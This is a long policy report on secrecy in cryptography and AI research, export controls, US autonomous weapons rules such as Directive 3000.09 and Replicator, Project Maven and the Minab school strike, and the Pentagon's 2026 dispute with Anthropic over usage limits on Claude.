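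Some of the NSA's fears were reasonable. Foreign governments could adopt ciphers it could not break, or learn that their own were weak. A published advance could also shorten the useful life of equipment that was expensive to replace. In 1982 American forces were still using some machines from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030. But American businesses were starting to depend on electronic communication and needed strong encryption to keep out criminals and foreign agents. As Wallerstein observes, too much secrecy about codes could therefore also damage national security.

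### Directive 189 and the export cases

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument about whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

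President Reagan largely accepted this in National Security Decision Directive 189, signed in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This excludes industrial development, design and production, and research that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons. To control the results of fundamental research it funds at a university or laboratory, the government must classify them. It may not restrict how researchers carry out or report unclassified fundamental research that it funds, except where a statute allows it. The directive was meant to stop officials from creating a vague category of research that was unclassified but still not free to publish. In 2001 President George W. Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that it was still in force.

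The exception for statutes left export law in place, and the next disputes were about software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. It soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The ruling lost its force when the court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

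### What secrecy delayed

The table compares four secret discoveries with their public counterparts. The last is a way of attacking ciphers by comparing the encrypted forms of pairs of slightly different messages. IBM's designers knew of it while developing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted for unclassified data. IBM told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked the company not to discuss. In 1994 an IBM designer explained that the secret was this method of attack.

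| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of a public key | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| A cipher of the RSA type | 1973 | 1977 | 4 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |

Ideas stayed secret longest when few outsiders were looking for them. Britain gained little from inventing public-key cryptography before academics did, because GCHQ found the method impractical on the computers of the time. The NSA's pressure on academics delayed individual papers and inventions by months at most.

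Export controls had more effect because they applied to products. In the 1990s American companies could generally sell only weakened encryption abroad. Its keys were so short that in 1995 a student with access to ordinary office computers broke one in about a week. Many web servers still accepted the weak ciphers long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use them. The controls presumably also let the NSA read foreign messages for longer than it otherwise could have, but the evidence for that benefit is secret.

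The researchers won partly because they worked outside the government. They held no clearances, and Congress had never made ideas about codes secret from the moment they were conceived, as it had done with ideas about atomic weapons in 1946. Universities defended them, newspapers took up their cases, and the Constitution protected speech. By the 1990s they also had powerful commercial allies, which atomic scientists had lacked, because banks and software companies needed the encryption that the government was trying to restrict.

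### The dispute over AI research

Military interest in AI could revive these restrictions. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect autonomous weapons to become central to many armies, possibly within five to ten years. Governments would then treat machine learning, the main technique behind modern AI, as a critical defence technology. Those in the lead would try to keep it by limiting exports, censoring papers and dividing research into secret compartments. The paper argues that this would damage science without stopping the weapons from spreading.

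Much of the software is already public, and engineers around the world know how to use it. The hardware is also modest. The V-BAT, a drone that can operate in swarms, runs its autonomy software on a small commercial module rated at 100 trillion operations a second. This is well below the American export threshold, which depends on both the number of operations a second and the length of the numbers in each operation. By that measure, the module reaches at most about a sixth of the limit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put the threshold at 48 times the module's rating, which overstates the gap because it leaves out the length of the numbers.

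They add that restricting people can backfire. In the 1950s the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had worked there for years, and he went on to lead China's rocket programme. They think military data for training the weapons is the scarce resource, so governments should protect that data and the trained models instead of controlling AI research in general.

The argument is convincing for a drone that recognises lorries, which needs only well-known methods, but weaker for the most capable systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves urge researchers to resist the use of large general-purpose models in weapons, because they could help machines fight with no people nearby. If they are right, secrecy about how to build the best models might slow the development of the weapons that worry them most.

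Supporters of restriction can also accept that rival states will rediscover almost anything, since a terrorist group may be unable to repeat the research but able to run a program that someone else has published. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Even a delay of a few months may help if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers had taken their belief in openness from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair. Some dangers from AI have no such repair, or only a slow and expensive one.

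These arguments support withholding finished tools more than censoring papers, and the American government recently restricted AI models in this way. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its most powerful models on national security grounds (The News International, *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions more than two weeks later, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Directive 189 offers little protection against such restrictions, because it covers federally funded research and private companies now build most of the leading models.

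### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. It accepted comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register each transfer in advance.

The draft would prohibit the export of technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious software. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also prohibit exporting AI agents that serve national defence. Agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. According to 荣's magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), this ban applies only to agents above a set level of performance. Large models would need a licence if they met any one of several conditions,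 including using at least $10^{26}$ calculations in training, having at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranking among the world's ten most capable.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters, would face controls because the company has not released it openly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be exempt, even though it ranks among the top ten, because anyone can already download it. In answers to reporters reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases. Developers would therefore have to tell the state before publishing restricted technology, but would seldom have to wait for its decision. That is closer to the NSA's voluntary review than to Groves's compartments,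 although notification would be compulsory.

The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from "non-state actors" and to keep AI under human control. China also has commercial reasons. Earlier in 2026 it blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, and the draft covers changes of ownership that put Chinese technology under foreign control. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and websites, which would let Chinese companies earn money abroad without handing over the models. The policy could also become stricter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

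### A cipher and a weapon

Simmons-Edler and colleagues can point to cryptography as a field in which research came to be published openly without the feared disaster. But publication may not help a weapon the way it helps a cipher. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a good cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Its designers can therefore publish the method and let strangers attack it. Only the key, which can be changed at any time, has to stay secret.

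In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher and let officials with legal authority recover the keys. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat the key-recovery feature. For its next standard cipher, the government held an open competition in which experts from many countries attacked each other's designs. It chose a Belgian entry in 2000, and in 2003 the NSA approved that cipher for protecting top secret information.

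Unlike a cipher, a weapon that recognises targets has no key that its owner can keep secret while the rest is public. An enemy who obtains the trained model can test paint and decoys on it until it mistakes a tank for a bus, and the owner may need to collect new data for months to correct the weakness. Outside researchers might find the same weakness first, as they do with ciphers, but an army at war may not be able to repair every weapon before the enemy reads their paper. Publishing the results of safety tests would reveal less than publishing the model.

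AI research is also much larger in scale than cryptography was. Wallerstein doubted that the NSA's review would work in other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA was expert in the subject. A single large AI conference now receives more than 20,000 submissions a year. Few concern weapons, but many describe better ways to recognise objects or steer robots, and a reviewer would struggle to predict which of those an army will use.

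## The United States autonomous weapons programme

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) publishes its rules for approving autonomous weapons but does not disclose which weapons it has approved. It issued the rules, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and rewrote them in January 2023.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's rewritten *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of one model. A drone that searches an area for any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, even though people chose the area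 and the model.

A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous, depending partly on how its crew uses it. The crew must use tactics that make the chosen target likely to be the only one in view when the missile's sensor switches on.

Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-ranking American officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

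At the first review, the officials verify that the weapon is designed to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also check how the design limits failures and risks to anything that is not a target, what tests the developers plan, and whether government lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review, which examines whether US forces can use the weapon lawfully. The second review requires a final legal review, trained operators, tests against realistic enemy countermeasures, and a demonstration that programmers can quickly correct unexpected behaviour.

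Early research needs no senior approval. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters that it does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. For most projects, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. Fielding means operational use, which excludes tests and experiments. Engineers can therefore build and test early prototypes before senior officials review them.

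The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and three kinds of autonomous ones. The first defends bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and the second defends uncrewed vehicles on operations. An operator must be able to stop both of these kinds. The third uses only non-lethal means such as jamming. All three may select only equipment as targets.

| Example | Category | Senior approval |
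|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator chooses each target | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Needed twice |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under supervision | Autonomous, supervised | Not needed |
| Base defence gun that selects human attackers by itself | Autonomous, supervised | Needed twice |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy drones to disrupt | Autonomous, non-lethal | Not needed |
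| Naval mine or cyber weapon | Outside the directive | Not needed |

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". An army that updates a drone's software every month could treat each update as too small to require new reviews, although it would still have to test the new software.

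In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. But a waiver does not cover the legal reviews that a separate section requires the armed services to carry out.

### No human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons and that, contrary to what many people believe, the directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who selects the targets of each attack. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same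 weapon. A commander who studies an area, chooses a type of target and sets a time limit may satisfy the requirement without seeing what the weapon attacks.

The directive is also ambiguous about weapons with several modes. Its definition covers any weapon that can choose its own targets, and a drone with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes normally needs senior approval. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. A developer could install software that lets a drone choose targets, declare that nobody intends to use it, and argue that the drone needs no review. Commanders would need approval before using the autonomous mode in combat, but outsiders could not see whether they had asked for it.

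Analysts disagreed about the purpose of the 2023 revision. Horowitz called the changes minor and explained that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to make it easier to add autonomous weapons to the arsenal. Both could be right, because a clearer procedure is also easier for developers to complete.

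### What the Pentagon discloses about its reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. The Navy had used the autonomous Phalanx gun for decades, but the directive exempted it as a supervised defensive weapon. The statement also did not cover research that had not yet reached formal development.

By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer say whether any weapon had been through its review process for lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of attempts to find out. A spokesperson repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons and gave no reason. In August a senior defence expert said that the department had started the process but that the details were "not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon had entered review by then,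 but not that officials had approved it.

Congress has since demanded more information for itself. The Congressional Research Service lists three requirements:

- A law for fiscal year 2024 gives the defence secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive and explain it.
- A law for 2025 requires a comprehensive report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
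- A law for 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

The annual reports go to the defence committees, so legislators may know the answer that the public lost access to in 2023. A further defence bill in 2026 would write parts of the directive into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. It would also require human judgment without defining the term, so the central ambiguity would remain.

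The directive may have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate weapon carries out the strike. Under that definition, some software that runs only at a headquarters could need senior approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

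### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many. Hicks presented them as a way to overcome China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and troops. An enemy would have to spread its fire over many targets and might use an expensive interceptor on a cheap drone.

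The Pentagon named some of the systems. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, which circles before diving into a target; Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones; and Performance Drone Works' C-100. Officials described others only by type, such as uncrewed boats and defences against drones. When the Pentagon announced the first group in May 2024, it acknowledged that part of the group was classified. Seven companies were to supply software for autonomy and control.

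Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The word "autonomous" in the programme's description could refer to navigation alone, and a drone that flies itself to an area may still need an operator to order the attack. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the military's purchase of the Switchblade 600 whether any Replicator drone can choose its own targets.

The Pentagon wanted about $1 billion over three years for Replicator: $300 million moved from other programmes, $200 million in new money for 2024 and a request for $500 million for 2025. Some members of Congress complained that they had trouble getting information about the programme and asked for briefings on its systems and how forces would use them. The Congressional Research Service warned that a lack of information, even in classified channels, could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had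 properly analysed the costs and capabilities. Some potential suppliers called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing".

In July 2024 the department's inspector general announced an investigation of Replicator. The Congressional Research Service described the investigation as still under way in January 2026. One question about the programme was whether small, cheap drones had the range for a war across the Pacific.

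By the August 2025 deadline, the military had fielded hundreds of systems rather than the thousands it had aimed for, according to one former defence official. Legislators and voters had known the target from the start, so they could see that the programme had missed it, but they could not tell from public information whether the cause was money, factories, software or the choice of drones.

Hegseth then gave the part of Replicator concerned with stopping small drones to a new task force, and the rest went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works with the military's Special Operations Command. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether the group had anyone dedicated to analysing harm to civilians. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems.

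### The 2026 audit of the Pentagon's AI guidelines

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's broader guidelines on "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how well the department was applying these guidelines.

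The department had approved ten posts for the office in charge but had filled only three by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work across the armed services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets. By April 2026 the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in a plan it adopted in 2022.

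GAO also surveyed ten parts of the military about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents reported that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI guidelines. Four had identified no operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that the projects included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

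Ten projects are too few to represent a department that had counted 378 uses of AI and expected the true total to be higher. A project can also be safe without using the official terms. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem because they describe the central office. Reviewers under Directive 3000.09 must check that an AI weapon follows these guidelines, and an office with three staff can give them little help.

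Secrecy made some of the safety work harder. The Marine Corps told GAO that the tools for applying the guidelines were not available on classified systems, where developers do much of the most sensitive work. The Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

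### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the guidelines office was short of staff, the Pentagon was planning a much larger organisation to field the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A combatant command directs forces from several services in one region or for one kind of operation. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own branch of the command.

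*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable for the command from a one-page memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The planners were to send instructions to the armed forces by 4 December and discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is due to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

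Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could let it buy equipment and develop its own specialists as the Army and Navy do. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the powers already available if no legislation passes. The command may therefore already be taking shape while Congress debates it.

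The command could also complicate the senior reviews. Directive 3000.09 expects the services and other developers to submit weapons for approval, and combatant commanders must stay within the approved uses. The command would have both duties because it would both buy and use autonomous weapons, and its main purpose is to field them quickly. Outside interests are a further complication. According to Bot Mutiny, Hegseth announced a related study led by Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey. Luckey co-founded Anduril, which supplied drones to Replicator.

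### Is there an arms race with China?

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the rivalry in military AI is not an arms race, partly because spending on it was small. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity than battleships, and armies adopt it for maintenance and logistics as well as for weapons.

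Spending has grown since then. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion, or about 1.3 percent of the annual budget. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, puts that budget at $1 trillion, 13 percent more than the year before. The two shares measure different things, since the earlier one covers research on all kinds of AI and this one covers drones and boats as well as software. Both still suggest that autonomy is a small part of American military spending, and it cannot explain most of the budget's increase.

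China's spending is harder to judge because Beijing announces a total defence budget each year but publishes no figure for autonomous weapons. The announced budget rose 7.2 percent in 2025 to about $250 billion. The Pentagon estimated that actual spending in 2024 was 40 to 90 percent higher than announced. For AI, researchers have had to rely on purchasing records. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it. They thought this was roughly comparable to American spending, but public contracts would not reveal the most secret projects.

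China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large undersea drones and ground combat robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. As with Replicator, foreign observers could photograph the machines but could not tell how autonomous they were. The Chinese government has also published principles for military AI, including a 2021 paper calling for human control over weapons. It has not published an approval procedure like Directive 3000.09, and no independent auditor like GAO reports on its programmes. The United States is more open about its rules, budgets and failures, though not about which weapons can choose their own targets.

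An arms race also requires each side to respond to the other. Hicks explicitly presented Replicator as an answer to China. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that Chinese strategists followed American military AI closely and feared falling behind. But both countries have other reasons to buy drones. Replicator drew on the war in Ukraine, where forces using thousands of cheap drones a month held off a larger army, and any military that watched the war might have bought more drones even without a rival.

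The term "arms race" fits the American side better by 2026 than it did when Scharre wrote, because the Pentagon is creating new organisations and setting deadlines explicitly to move faster. But public evidence does not establish a matching acceleration in China, so calling this an arms race still goes beyond the evidence. Some who call for speed also stand to profit from it. The Brennan Center quotes Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, as blaming regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. During the missile gap, the Air Force's high estimates of the Soviet threat similarly supported its requests for more missiles.

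Senior American officials have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, but they have not publicly confirmed whether it already has. China hides whether it is developing such weapons, so it is difficult to tell whether this condition has been met. Suspicion could lead the United States to the same decision as proof, as it did when the Americans could not see Soviet missile sites.

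Scharre's main worry was that competition could lead militaries to neglect safety, which can happen even without an arms race. There are signs of this in Washington, where in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half. Directive 3000.09 relies on that office to oversee standards for realistic tests and to decide what further testing a weapon needs when its software changes.

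### How much to disclose

The Pentagon cites operational security to justify its silence about Replicator. An enemy that knew a drone's radio frequencies could prepare to jam it. One that knew the number and range of the drones could work out how many interceptors it needed and where the Americans planned to fight, and one that understood the recognition software could design decoys. Hicks also wanted to reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing", so that a disclosure could deter China when it mattered most. These are good reasons to hide technical details and the size of the stockpile, at least for a while.

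The reasons for keeping weapons development secret are weaker reasons to hide whether officials are following their own rules. The Brennan Center argues that the Pentagon often conceals basic facts from Congress and the public, including which types of AI it is adopting, whether they work and whether their use complies with the laws of war. It adds that companies' trade secrets may leave the Pentagon itself without the data it needs to check them. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an October 2026 Pentagon memo blamed "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission on outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information.

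Congress can examine secret programmes through classified reports, but the public may not see the findings until much later. For GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), auditors spent more than two years examining the Navy's uncrewed vessels and aircraft and interviewed over 200 officials. They found that leadership changes and competition with traditional ships for funding had held the programme back. Congress received the classified report in March 2025, in time to use its findings. A public version without the sensitive details followed in June 2026, after the Navy had reorganised its programme and Congress had repealed a law that GAO wanted it to consider amending.

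The Pentagon could disclose more about its autonomous weapons without describing any of them. It could publish the number of senior reviews, approvals and waivers each year. Its spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapons needed review, but the Pentagon has declined to answer the same question since. Chinese analysts can draw conclusions from that refusal, much as Georgy Flerov inferred the existence of the American atomic project when papers stopped appearing. Secrecy may therefore reveal much the same thing that officials might fear disclosing with a first approval, that an American weapon is nearly ready.

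## AI companies and targeting software in classified operations

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from private companies. Once their software runs on classified networks, the companies may know little more than the public about how the military uses it. The best-known example is Project Maven, which uses AI to help find targets.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project trained software to find and label vehicles and other objects in the footage. Google joined as a subcontractor, so its name did not appear on the main contract, and few of its employees knew about the work. In emails that The New York Times later published, the senior Google scientist Fei-Fei Li advised colleagues on publicity: "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI."

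The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

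The protest changed the supplier but did not stop the programme. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, under a contract now worth $1.3 billion, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The protest was possible because Google's staff could find out what their colleagues were doing and talk about it. Engineers with security clearances who disclosed classified work in the same way could face prosecution.

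### From sensor data to a decision

Maven began with drone video, but it now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and other sources. Image-recognition models mark objects that might be military, and the software places them on a shared map alongside intelligence reports. Users can then propose an object as a target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), the system uses Anthropic's model Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. A person then decides whether to attack.

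Because of that last step, Maven counts as targeting software, not an autonomous weapon, so it does not need the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using the targeting software Maven had, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But some of the people Maven replaces would have been checking each other's work. Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers in that corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose rate could fall below 30 percent in snow.

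The person who approves an attack also depends on what the system displays. If a building's label is out of date, that person can study the screen carefully and still approve the wrong target.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final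 Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American Tomahawk missile.

Erfan (2026) recalls in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. In March, The New York Times reported that American investigators had provisionally traced it to old intelligence data. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guards base, and its building had once been part of that base.

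Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

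Palantir and the officials could both be right, since software may work as its designers intended and still recommend a school as a target if its data is old. The more important question is whether a larger staff with more time would have looked at a recent satellite image and noticed the mistake. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, which is a poor guide to how carefully anyone checked the Minab site because many teams work at once and planners may have chosen fixed targets long before the war.

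Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked at a Stanford workshop in June, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with military victory.

The Pentagon has released very little. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised a thorough investigation in March. According to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News,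 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the investigation had been almost finished for months but that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November.

Outsiders could therefore count the dead and identify the likely missile, but they could not tell what Maven had displayed, who approved the attack or how long that person had to decide.

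### What a developer can see

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike: "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He said Anthropic's principle was that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed it. The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

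The objection is fair, although Amodei may well be right. Maven's design includes a human decision, and David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, also believes a person made the final choice at Minab. But both men were reasoning from how the system normally works, and neither has published evidence about this strike.

Court documents explain why Amodei did not know. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Lin therefore calls Anthropic's usage rules "a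 purely contractual limit", which the company has no technical means of enforcing.

A company that hosts its customer's data has more control. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after learning from press reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could act because the unit depended on its cloud service, but it had not found the problem itself. Earlier that year, it had admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

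### The dispute over usage limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic received top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its contracts always barred mass surveillance of Americans and what the company called "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company lifted most of them but kept those two.

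On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that would compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might become vital to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them and the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve its reliability. He also said the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

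On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its formal reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports link the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

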